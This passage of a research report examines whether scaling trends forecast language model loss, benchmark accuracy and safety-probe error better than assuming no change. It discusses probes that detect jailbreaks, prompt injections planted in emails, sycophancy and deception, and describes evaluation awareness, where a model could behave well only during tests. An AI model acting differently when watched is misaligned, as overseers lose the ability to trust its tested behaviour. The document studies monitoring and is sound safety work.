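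Short series have a similar effect. To make up for a university's short enrolment records, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga used forecasting models that other developers had already trained on large collections of unrelated series, with no further training on the university's data. When given outside information, such as how often people searched for the university's name, these models were competitive with classical methods and sometimes more accurate. The benefit depended on which group of students was being forecast and on how the researchers prepared the outside data.

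Structural breaks, meaning lasting changes in how the data arise, also favour the no-change forecast. Suppose a probe's error is 0.150 on two models, then the developer changes the training recipe, and the error is 0.200 on the next two. If size has no effect, the fifth model's error will be 0.200, exactly as the no-change method forecasts. A least-squares line through the four points treats the jump as a trend and forecasts 0.225 for the fifth model and 0.245 for the sixth. The no-change forecast recovers as soon as one model trained with the new recipe has been measured, while the line is still fitted partly to the old models.

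Forecasters who compare several complex methods can also choose the wrong one. M5 teams could submit many sets of forecasts but had to pick one for the final score. For 672 teams, the best submission would have beaten exponential smoothing, but only 415 teams picked one that did. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that the cause was probably misleading scores on the validation data, the recent sales that teams used to compare their methods. The winner guarded against this by testing on four separate 28-day periods and checking both the average and the variation of each model's error.

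Richer methods win when there is a stable pattern and enough data to learn it. In M5, much of the gain came from the weekly cycle. Richer methods also benefit from related series. Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six contests on Kaggle, the online platform that also hosted M5, in *Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*. They found that combinations of models trained across series tended to beat methods that treated each series alone. The contests used daily and weekly business data, often with extra information such as each series' store or product group. M4's series had less in common, which may be why its winners still used traditional statistics for each one.

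### How far a size ladder resembles these cases

A ladder of model sizes has fewer points than any series in these competitions. M3 required at least 14 values even for yearly series, so Pythia's eight models would not have qualified. With three to eight points, the methods that won M4 and M5 are realistic only if they can learn from other ladders. Otherwise, the choice is between no change, an average, and a curve with two or perhaps three parameters. For that choice, the failure of complex methods in M3 or M4 is mainly a reason to be cautious about adding a third parameter, such as a floor.

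Breaks are a serious risk on a ladder because developers change data, architecture and training methods between models. But they are less surprising than in economics, because a developer normally knows when the recipe has changed. The developer can then leave out the older models, or train a small model with the new recipe to see how much the measurement changes. Outside researchers may not have that information, which makes the no-change forecast more appealing to them.

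The comparison with exchange rates fails most clearly on the size of the drift relative to the noise. Suppose a currency drifts by 0.1% a month and its typical monthly move is 3%. Under the rule for a random walk with drift, adding the average past change would improve the forecast only with more than 900 months of data, or 75 years. Meese and Rogoff had about eight years of data. For Wu and Wei's truth probe, three rungs should be enough for a fitted trend to beat assuming no change.

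A researcher can also improve these odds, which an economist cannot do with past exchange rates. Training the same model several times from different random starting points and averaging the results reduces the noise. Spacing the model sizes further apart increases the change from one to the next without increasing the noise, but also makes it more likely that something else will change between them. Both methods require more computing power, so they are most practical with smaller models.

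None of this helps when the property has no consistent direction, which may be true of the share of connections in a circuit. In that case, M5's flat forecasts suggest that an average over all the rungs is the better choice. Forecasting competitions therefore do not support one default for every property of a model.

Other model families could provide what the related series provided in M5. Suppose several families have three evenly spaced rungs each, with the same slope and independent noise of standard deviation σ. A line fitted to one family alone has an expected squared miss of 3.33σ² one rung ahead, most of it from error in the slope. If the forecaster averages the slopes of J families and keeps each family's own level, this becomes

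σ² · (1 + 1/3 + 2/J)

With four model families, the shared-slope forecast has an expected squared error of 1.83σ². The no-change forecast has an expected squared error of at least 2σ², so the shared-slope forecast is more accurate on average even if there is no trend. A research group could assemble four families of three models each, whereas M5's winners had thousands of series.

Sharing an average slope helps only if the families' true slopes are similar. If those slopes vary with standard deviation s, using the average of four families adds 3s² to the expected squared error, so it beats fitting each family separately only if s is below about 0.71σ. For the truth probe, the scatter σ is 0.11, so the families' slopes would typically have to be within 0.08 per rung of their average, which is perhaps 0.18. Wu and Wei's three families are too few to test this.

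## How well do scaling laws extrapolate for loss and benchmark scores?

Loss is probably the easiest property of a language model to forecast with a trend. Developers can train hundreds of small models with one recipe, which gives them many more points to fit than the three to eight models in a typical size ladder. They also average each model's loss over millions of tokens, which removes most of the noise. Benchmark scores are noisier, and small models often score no better than chance, so the evidence for forecasting them with trends is more mixed.

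### Loss

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula for loss in 2022, together with a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the researcher fits the other five values. The A term shrinks as the model grows, and the B term shrinks as the training data grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. On a ladder such as Pythia, where every model trains on the same amount of data, the B term is constant, so loss follows a power law in model size plus a constant.

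Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, argue that this formula extrapolates poorly because B and β are the same for every model size. The formula therefore assumes that extra data help a small model exactly as much as a large one. In practice it ends up describing the middle of the fitted range best, while a forecaster needs it to be right beyond the top. Their alternative, called Farseer, lets the effect of data depend on size:

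L(N, D) = F(N) + B(N) · D^(−β(N))

F, B and β are now functions of N, each of the form e^(a·N^c + b), so there are nine constants to fit. Li and colleagues first compared pairs of models of the same size, one trained on √2 times as much data as the other. Subtracting one loss from the other removes F(N) and leaves only the effect of the data. They did this at every size, fitted curves to the resulting values of B and β, and then fitted F to the remaining loss.

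Li and colleagues trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million Nvidia H100 hours, and tested Farseer and the Chinchilla formula on six runs outside the fitted set. Farseer's loss predictions were off by 0.50% on average, and the Chinchilla formula's by 2.68%. That is an 81% reduction in error, not the 433% reported in their abstract, since an error can't fall by more than 100%. The largest test model had 25.1B parameters, which they put at more than ten times the largest scale they had fitted, and Farseer's prediction of its loss was off by 0.47%.

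These figures compare one formula with another, but we can use Pythia to roughly estimate the error from assuming no change. Its loss fell by 5% to 6% with each doubling of model size, so a no-change forecast over a tenfold increase would be about 21% too high. The error for a 25.1B model is probably smaller, because the floor makes up more of the loss as models grow. But even if it were only 7%, the Chinchilla formula's average error would be less than half of that, and Farseer's less than a tenth.

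The trend has such an advantage because it is large compared with the noise. The scatter left after Li and colleagues' fit was at most about 0.002 bits per character, under 1% of F(N), while doubling a model's size lowers the loss by several percent. Including larger models in the fit also helped. Farseer missed the loss of their 6.4B models by 0.60% when fitted only to models up to 1.9B, and by 0.06% when fitted to models up to 5.4B. Someone with only five models couldn't get this accuracy from Farseer, because five models are too few to fit its nine constants.

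### From loss to benchmark accuracy

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, and the usual score is the share that the model gets right. On a four-choice test, a model that guesses scores 25%, and no model can exceed 100%, so accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, rather than a power law in size. Small models may also be on the flat first part of the curve, where it is hard to predict from their scores when the rise will begin.

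Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, dealt with this by forecasting in two steps. They first used the Chinchilla formula to predict a model's task loss, which is low when the model gives the correct answers a high probability. They then converted task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

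where a, b, k and L₀ are fitted separately for each benchmark. Task loss is useful as a go-between because it can improve steadily even while accuracy is still close to chance.

Bhagia and colleagues built a ladder of 16 models by training four sizes, from 190M to 1.3B parameters, on four amounts of data each, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended a ratio of roughly 20 for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computing power. For the second step, Bhagia and colleagues could use about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of the models saved partway through training). Models of different sizes with the same task loss tended to have the same accuracy, so one curve relating task loss to accuracy could fit all of them.

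The forecasts covered two OLMo 2 models, a 7B model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13B model trained on 5 trillion. The 13B model was ten times the size of the largest ladder model and took about 200 times as much compute as the ladder's most compute-intensive run. Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B. On four of the benchmarks, both forecasts were within 2 points of the actual scores.

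The forecasts for ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, were much worse, with a relative error of about 17% for both models. Most of that error came from the first step, which predicted too high a task loss. When Bhagia and colleagues used the model's loss on ordinary web text instead of its task loss, the error for the 7B model fell to 1.4%. But forecasters have to choose which loss to use before seeing the large model's score, and the same substitution raised the error on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 0.7% to 5.0% for the 13B model.

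Benchmarks whose task loss fluctuated more across the last ten checkpoints of a small model tended to have larger forecast errors on the 7B model, with a correlation of 0.82. Researchers can measure this fluctuation before training a large model and use it as a warning of possible forecast errors.

### Why the verdicts on benchmark trends differ

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They plotted performance against the models' loss for 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 tasks (39%) showed smooth improvement that a straight line could describe after a simple transformation. On the others, performance got worse as loss fell, changed direction, showed no trend, was too noisy, or stayed flat and then rose abruptly.

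The trend for a given task also depended on details of the experiment. For example, Lourie and colleagues compared two groups' models that were trained on the same kind of text. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data but improved smoothly in the other group's. The two groups had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. Which of two collections of web pages appeared to produce better models also depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code.

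In December 2025, Apple researchers reported that benchmark scores were quite predictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the go-between and fitted accuracy directly to C, the computing power used in training:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The formula has only two constants, but it can still produce an S-shaped curve because the power law applies to the logarithm of accuracy. They forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as any in the fit. The forecasts missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points across 12 benchmarks, from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

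These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two groups studied different tasks under different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks, kept the training data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. They say that forecasts become reliable only above a minimum amount of training, which varies by benchmark. These restrictions would probably have excluded several of the irregular patterns that Lourie and colleagues found. The restrictions are reasonable, but they also exclude many of the abilities that a developer worried about safety would most like to forecast, which are those that small models don't yet have.

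Krajewski and colleagues also extrapolated only a short distance. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, computing power grows with the square of model size, so 6.7 times the computing power means a model only about 2.6 times as large, which is one step up in the Qwen2.5 family. The short distance helps explain a disagreement about method. Bhagia and colleagues missed by more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy from size and data in a single step, while Krajewski and colleagues found that a direct fit beat two-step methods, with an average miss of 1.5 points compared with 4.4 and 4.7. Bhagia and colleagues had 16 small models, trained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, and had to forecast models trained on about 380 and 570 tokens per parameter with up to 200 times the computing power. Fitting dozens of runs and extrapolating a short distance is much easier, so the result from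 Krajewski and colleagues doesn't show that a direct fit would still do better over a long distance.

Krajewski and colleagues also tried a more flexible version of their curve with a bend in it. It fitted the smaller runs more closely than the plain power law, but its forecasts were slightly worse on average. In the forecasting competitions, too, a closer fit to past data often failed to produce a better forecast.

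A low average error doesn't by itself show that a fitted curve predicts better than assuming no change. An average error of 2 points is excellent if accuracy rises by 20 points between the largest fitted model and the target, but if accuracy rises by only 2 points, the no-change forecast does just as well. A rise that small is quite plausible for a single step up in model size on a benchmark where models already score 80% or 90%.

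The 39% figure also doesn't measure how often extrapolating a trend would beat assuming no change. If performance declines steadily as models improve, a line can extrapolate the decline well, even though Lourie and colleagues count it as irregular. On a task with no trend, assuming no change or taking an average should be better. If performance is flat and then rises abruptly, a line fitted to the flat part and a no-change forecast will have nearly the same error.

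### Tests that include the last value

Researchers have directly compared forecasts of training curves with a no-change forecast, which repeats the last value seen. The training-curve forecasts use the early part of one model's training to predict the rest, so they extrapolate over training time rather than model size.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs. They tested ordinary curve fitting, which used only the numbers, and large language models, which could also use a description of the experiment and some of its code. Each forecaster received the first 20% of a run and predicted the curve at eight later points, from 30% to the end. Zhao and colleagues calculated each forecaster's skill from a geometric mean over the runs.

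| Type of run | Best curve fitter's skill | Best language model's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (loss) | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuning (loss) | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Reinforcement learning (mostly reward) | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Runs shared by the public (mixed) | 0.07 | 0.31 |

LC-PFN, a neural network trained on artificial learning curves, was the best curve fitter for loss during pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its error was about a third of the no-change forecast's. The choice of method mattered a good deal. Among forecasters not trained on other real runs, no other conventional method, including a fitted power law, scored above 0.46 on these runs.

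Reward curves, which track a model's performance during reinforcement learning, are much noisier than loss curves, and the best curve fitter barely did better on them than a forecast that repeats the last value. Runs shared by the public were even harder to forecast, and Zhao and colleagues traced most of the drop in forecasting skill to sparse records. When they thinned the detailed curves to as few points as the public ones, with similar noise, even a curve chosen with hindsight did almost as badly as on the public runs. Both results fit the break-even calculation, in which fewer points and more noise favor the no-change forecast.

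When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the complete curves of three similar past runs, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. A numerical method given the same three curves did about as well, with a skill of 0.82 compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benefit therefore came mostly from the extra curves, not from the language model's ability to reason about them. M5's winners had the same advantage, and the result is encouraging for pooling several size ladders.

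Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts of a different kind of curve, which tracks the best result found so far by an AI agent carrying out research by itself. This curve stays flat for long stretches and then jumps. On single runs, no method beat assuming the last value would stay the same. GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of −0.11 and LC-PFN had −0.08. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given several runs on the same task and forecast their median final score, its skill rose to 0.33.

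Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, built a forecaster that learns entirely from past curves. It calculates the average curve and how values at different stages of training vary together. For example, if runs with an unusually low error after 10 passes through the data also tended to finish low, it lowers its forecast for a new run with the same early pattern. They tested it on neural networks trained for 50 passes on each of 35 datasets, with 1,000 test curves per dataset. Across all datasets combined, it beat fitted power laws, LC-PFN and assuming no change from the last visible value. Its lead was largest when only a small part of the curve was visible. As more of the curve becomes visible, the last visible value gets closer to the final one and is harder to beat.

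Applying these skill scores to size ladders would be a mistake, because a training run can supply dozens of closely spaced measurements of one model under one recipe, while each rung of a ladder is a separate model. A lucky or unlucky start can also affect a whole run, which makes the latest value more informative than it would be on a ladder. The effect of noise and the usefulness of related curves seem more likely to carry over than the scores themselves.

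### When the recipe changes

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use it as a shared measure of progress when they set safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. (The record gives log-perplexity, which is another name for loss.)

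*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures, plotted against the models' dates. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. If a developer's models and data grow by the same factor every year, the Chinchilla formula instead predicts that each year's improvement will be smaller than the last.

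Suppose someone at the break had forecast the loss one year later by extending the old line, which would give a fall of 0.022. If the new rate lasts the whole year, the loss will fall by 0.156, so the trend forecast will miss by 0.134 and the no-change forecast by 0.156. The trend forecast therefore has a skill of only 0.14. It is more accurate because it gives a fall in loss, but both forecasts miss most of the improvement.

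A change of slope causes more error in the no-change forecast than a single jump in level does, because the forecast falls behind again with each new model. A line fitted to all 13 models also falls behind, because the older models make its slope too shallow.

According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because most of the company's progress came from later stages of training. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the slope then changed because OpenAI fixed a long-running problem with scaling up pretraining and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch is partly catching up and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is a measurement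 artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. But it would be surprising if an artifact alone explained a fall this large, and the models' capabilities improved markedly at the same time.

A scaling law describes what happens when a developer makes a model larger with the same training recipe, but recipes change quickly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effect of these changes at small scale. They trained models on combinations of the publicly known training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared the models' benchmark scores. By 2025, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient in its use of computing power, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a law fitted to the 2019 recipe would overstate the computing power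 needed to reach a given score with the 2025 recipe by a factor of about 44.

Loss also doesn't measure the effects of later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, notes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Developers use that later stage to train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, so a good forecast of loss is weak evidence about how the finished model will behave.

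Outsiders may also learn late that the trend has changed. OpenAI published its figures about nine months after the break, and until then anyone without access to them would have had no reason to abandon the old trend.

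## Do fitted trends predict how readable a larger model's activations are?

For safety probes, a fitted power law has forecast results on larger models better than assuming no change. In tests by Wu and Wei, it was moderately better at the next model size up and much better at sizes beyond that, while straight lines fitted to the same data did worse than assuming no change. The error of probes that separate tests from ordinary use follows a less regular pattern, rising with size in one model family and going up and down in another.

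### Six tasks, 20 models and two kinds of probe

Wu and Wei first needed harder data, because scores that start high leave little room for a trend. On 14 publicly available safety datasets, a classifier that looks only at which words and word pairs occur reached an AUROC of at least 0.70, so much of the answer could be predicted from vocabulary alone. With just 32 labelled training examples, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 on half of these datasets.

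They therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one truth pair, the same man served in the US Army (true) or the US Marine Corps (false). In a sycophancy pair, an assistant agrees with a user's claim in both texts, but the claim is false in one. A policy-violation pair shows the same content next to a rule it breaks and next to a rule it doesn't. The other three datasets share a set of harmful requests, each with a harmless near-copy. The requests appear alone (general harm), inside text meant to make a model comply (jailbreak), or inside material that an AI agent reads, such as an email (prompt injection). Each dataset has at least a million training examples and another 36,000 for testing.

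All 20 models were base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to act as assistants. They were seven sizes of Qwen2.5, four each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, three of Ministral-3 and two of OLMo-3.

Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on each model. The last-token probe is linear and reads one layer at the end of the prompt. The other, called CC++, reads every layer at every token, smooths the scores and keeps the highest. On the 7B Qwen2.5 model, CC++ has 100,352 weights and the last-token probe has 3,584. They trained both probes on ten amounts of data, from 32 labelled examples to a million, and averaged three runs for each amount.

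### The fitted laws

With a million labels, probe error fell with model size along a power law:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, so A is the error of a 1B model. For the CC++ truth probe on Qwen2.5, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216. The largest model has 72.7 billion parameters, which gives

E = 0.147 × 72.7^(−0.216) = 0.147 × 0.396 = 0.058

The 72B model's measured error was 0.056. Wu and Wei had used that model in the fit, so this agreement is not a successful forecast. When they fitted the law to only the five models up to 14B, it forecast an error of 0.065 for the 32B model. The line through all seven models gives 0.069 at that size, and the 32B model's measured error is above that line by no more than 0.012, so the forecast was too low by between 0.004 and 0.016.

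The other tasks have different constants. The last column of the table shows how much the error falls when size grows by a factor of 2.3, the average step between Qwen2.5 models.

| Task (CC++ probe, Qwen2.5) | Error at 1B (A) | Exponent (α) | Fall per average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 29% |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | 29% |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 16% |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 16% |
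| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 15% |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 13% |

A further law describes what happens with fewer labels. As the number of labels D grows, the error falls from 0.5 (guessing) towards E(N):

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

B is a constant, about 3,400 for the truth probe. Labels and size enter only through D√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance. (The last-token probe needs one more constant, because its error falls more gradually.)

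For the 72B model with 1,000 labels, the label law gives 0.058 + 0.442 × 3,400 / (3,400 + 8,530), or 0.184. In the measurements, that model had already reached 0.15 with about 790 labels. The prediction is therefore too pessimistic by more than 0.03, even though Wu and Wei fitted the law to these same data.

### One rung ahead

Each of the 72 one-rung forecasts uses a million labels and is fitted to at least three smaller models. Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 have too few sizes to be included.

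| Forecast | Within 25% of the measured error (72 forecasts) | Within 25% where the measured error was 0.1 or less (53 forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 72% | 74% |
| No change | 49% | 45% |
| Straight line through the two largest models | 43% | 43% |
| Straight line through all models | 18% | 15% |

The power law's lead of 24 percentage points over no change looks smaller when measured by median relative forecast error. That error was 19% for the power law, about a quarter lower than the 26% for no change. The power law also forecast better when fitted to more models. On Qwen2.5, 7 of its 12 forecasts came within 0.02 of the measured error when it was fitted to three models, and 10 of 12 did when it was fitted to six.

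Assuming no change can do fairly well on this test even when a trend is real. The assumption passes whenever the error falls by less than a fifth from one model to the next, and the average drop is smaller than that on four of the six tasks. A forecaster who needs only a rough figure for the next size up therefore loses little accuracy by not fitting a trend, except on tasks like general harm and sycophancy, where the error falls quickly.

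The straight lines are fitted to the error itself, not its logarithm, against the logarithm of size. On these axes a power law flattens as models grow, while a straight line keeps falling. If the error on general harm followed its fitted power law exactly, a line through the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models would forecast 0.014 for the 7B model, where the law gives 0.023, and would drop just below zero at 14B. A line through only the two largest models follows the recent slope more closely, but it magnifies the noise in those two measurements. That fits the break-even calculation, in which a line through two models beats assuming no change only if the step is more than twice the noise.

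The three trend methods rank in the same order on the absolute score, with the line through the two largest models second at 54%. But a tolerance of 0.02 is generous for a good probe. If the true error is 0.06, a forecast of 0.08 passes, although it is a third too high.

### Further up the ladder

The longer-horizon test fitted trends to only the Qwen2.5 models up to 3B and made forecasts for models up to 24 times the size of the largest one fitted. The table gives the results for all four larger models, across the same 11 combinations of probe and task.

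| Model forecast | Size relative to 3B | Power law within 0.02 | No change within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.5 times | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 4.8 times | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 10.6 times | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 23.5 times | 73% | 18% |

The power law's forecasts did not get worse as the gap in model size grew, but the no-change forecast was less accurate than the power law after a single step up in size. On the truth task, for example, the fitted error falls from 0.115 at 3B to 0.058 at 72B, so a no-change forecast of 0.115 is 0.057 above the fitted value.

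The shape of the curve mattered more than the number of models it was fitted to. For the 32B and 72B models together, the power law fitted to three models was within 0.02 of the measured value in 68% of cases, and a power law fitted to just the 1.5B and 3B models was that close in 59%. The straight line fitted to all three models was that close in only 14% of cases, compared with 23% for assuming no change.

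These forecasts would have failed if probe error had stopped falling somewhere above 3B parameters. Wu and Wei tested for this by fitting two formulas that include a minimum error. The fitted minimum was zero on five tasks and at most 0.002 on policy violation. Probe error therefore shows little sign of levelling off up to 72B, but it could still do so in models many times larger.

The evidence for the longer horizon comes from a single model family. For the 32B and 72B models, the fitted trend beats assuming no change by 45 percentage points, but the 95% interval is wide, from 9 to 77.

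### How well the result holds up

Wu and Wei had a chance to suit the law to the data. They write that they recorded each forecast before measuring the larger model, but they derived the form of the law from fits to all seven Qwen2.5 sizes, and 48 of the 72 forecasts are for Qwen2.5 models. This gave them only limited freedom, because the power law is the standard choice for such data and has only two constants. Measuring error instead of AUROC may have helped more, because it makes the points fall on a straight line.

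Results from the other families partly address this objection. Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 provide 24 forecasts for models that weren't used to choose the curve. Error also fell with model size for both probes in all 30 combinations of task and family. Good fits for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are weaker evidence, because a line always fits OLMo-3's two points exactly and often comes close to fitting Ministral-3's three.

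The slope varies too much across those families to settle on one value. On truth, α ranges from 0.10 for Ministral-3 to 0.41 for Qwen3.5. For steps of the average Qwen2.5 size, the slopes have a standard deviation of about 0.10 per step. That is slightly above 0.08, the point at which borrowing an average slope from four families stops helping forecasts for a family with three model sizes. Some of the spread is noise, because Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 cover narrow ranges of size, but it is still a reason to fit each family separately when enough sizes exist.

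How many sizes are enough can be seen within Qwen2.5. Wu and Wei refitted the CC++ truth law to every run of neighbouring models.

| Models in the fit | Largest size divided by smallest | Range of fitted exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 to 3.1 | −0.08 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 4.3 to 6.2 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| 4 | 9.5 to 15.4 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 21.2 to 29.9 | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| 7 | 147 | 0.22 |

A forecast fitted to two models could predict that doubling the size raises the error by 6% or cuts it by a third, depending on the pair. This variation may come partly from the models' designs, since the 7B model has fewer layers than the 3B. The exponent stabilizes once the sizes span a factor of about ten. Qwen3.5 barely spans that range, and the other three families span less, so they can't show whether four models are enough elsewhere.

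The case for fitting a trend is weakest for policy violation. The exponent was 0.08 for OLMo-3, 0.07 for Ministral-3 and 0.04 for Gemma-4, which means that doubling the model's size lowers the error by only 3% to 5%. The fitted trend therefore gives almost the same forecast for the next model as assuming no change. Wu and Wei suggest that noisy labels may explain why this task fits its power law less closely than the others do. The labels come from a mixture of human votes, listed categories and AI judges.

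Whole learning curves are harder to forecast than the error at a million labels. For the next model size up, the fitted trend was within 0.02 of the measured value at 47% of 702 points along the curves. When fitted to three small models and used to forecast the 32B and 72B models, it was within 0.02 at 39% of points, still well above the 9% for assuming no change. A team with a few hundred labels should expect larger forecast errors than the result at a million labels suggests.

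The exponent of one half on N in the label law is also uncertain. When fitted separately to each model family for the CC++ truth probe, the exponent was 0.51 on Qwen2.5, where Wu and Wei derived the one-half value, but 0.11 on Ministral-3 and 0.64 on Qwen3.5. Letting it vary hardly improved the forecasts, so fixing it at one half makes them only a little less accurate.

Imperfect curves can still be good enough for making a decision. Wu and Wei took 45 cases in which a team could reach a target error either by collecting more labels or by moving to a larger model. Following their laws led to the cheaper option in 33 cases, compared with 26 for a simple rule of moving to the larger model once the current curve had flattened. The test included only cases where one option cost at least twice as much as the other, so it left out closer calls, which would have been harder.

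A change in training can shift the whole curve. Probes did better on models that had been trained further, which is the kind developers deploy. With 100,000 labels, the last-token truth probe's error on Qwen2.5-Instruct, the assistant version of Qwen2.5, was 60% to 87% of its error on the base model. Laws fitted to the base models predicted worse probe performance than was measured in all 56 cases, by 0.084 on average. When Wu and Wei refitted the size law to the smaller Instruct models, all four forecasts for the next size were within 0.02 of the measured value, compared with two of the four no-change forecasts. The extra training therefore seems to change the curve's level more than its slope.

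It is unclear which parameter count to use for N in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. The last-token law for its family predicts an error of 0.028 if N is 35 billion and 0.089 if N is 3 billion. The measured error was 0.044.

### Other properties that probes read

*Caught in the Act* (2025) found a strong correlation between model size and the accuracy of linear probes for deception. That agrees with Wu and Wei's results, but a correlation is weaker evidence than a scored forecast. Probes may also do better on larger models partly because the deception in those models' text is clearer. When told to deceive, Qwen 1.5B produced arguments classified as deceptive 66.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for Qwen 14B.

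Outside safety, *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) trained probes to identify which misconception lies behind a wrong answer to a mathematics question. Scores on six models from 2.6B to 9.2B were 0.371, 0.361, 0.349, 0.330, 0.342 and 0.389, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Probes for whether an answer was correct did improve on the same models, from 0.575 to 0.706, with two dips. The models come from different families, and the three largest had their weights compressed to 4 bits, so differences in scores can't be attributed to size alone. Still, a forecaster can't assume that every property becomes easier to read because one does.

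### Awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It concerns safety researchers because a model with this ability could behave well only during tests. A probe can measure how well the model's activations separate test prompts from ordinary ones.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues reported a power law relating evaluation awareness to model size across 15 models from 0.27B to 70B parameters. In each layer, they took the average difference in activations between test-like and deployment-like prompts, using 203 synthetic examples. They then measured how well that direction separated the two kinds of prompt among 400 prompts from another dataset, and kept the best layer for each model. The distance between AUROC and 0.5 tended to grow with model size.

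Chaudhary and colleagues proposed the law to forecast larger models but did not hold one out to test it. The 15 models came from four families. Gemma-3 had five sizes, but most of the other families had only one or two, so the trend could reflect differences between families as well as size. Gemma-3-27B was far from the trend. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen models out of the main analysis because they suspected that Qwen's training data had included benchmark questions. But their appendix shows that the Qwen models did not follow the trend, so leaving them out made the law look more general than it was.

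Manek (June 2026) repeated the measurement on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5, in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5B to 0.792 at 3B, dropped to 0.690 at 7B, and was 0.754 at 14B and 0.730 at 32B. With 400 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so random variation in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the drop at 7B. Two checks found no sign that any model family had memorised the test questions, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

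Manek did not compare forecasting methods, but the published figures make a comparison possible. The table uses probe error, calculated from AUROC, and a power law fitted to all the smaller models, with sizes taken from the models' names.

| Qwen2.5 model | Measured probe error | Power law | No change | Average of the smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.310 | 0.168 | 0.208 | 0.235 |
| 14B | 0.246 | 0.256 | 0.310 | 0.254 |
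| 32B | 0.270 | 0.251 | 0.246 | 0.252 |
| Average miss | | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.033 |

The power law is slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but only because its slope is almost zero once the fit includes the 7B model, so its forecast is close to an average. The plain average has a little over half the error of either method. Three forecasts on one series of models can't establish much, but we would expect this result when a property varies without a consistent direction.

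Probe performance does change consistently with model size in Gemma 2, but in the opposite direction to Chaudhary and colleagues' law. AUROC falls from 0.756 for the 2B model to 0.660 for the 9B model and 0.586 for the 27B model. A power law fitted to the two smaller models forecasts a probe error (1 − AUROC) of 0.433 for the 27B model, close to the measured 0.414, while assuming no change from the 9B model gives 0.340. A forecaster who used the published trend from other families would have expected the error to fall.

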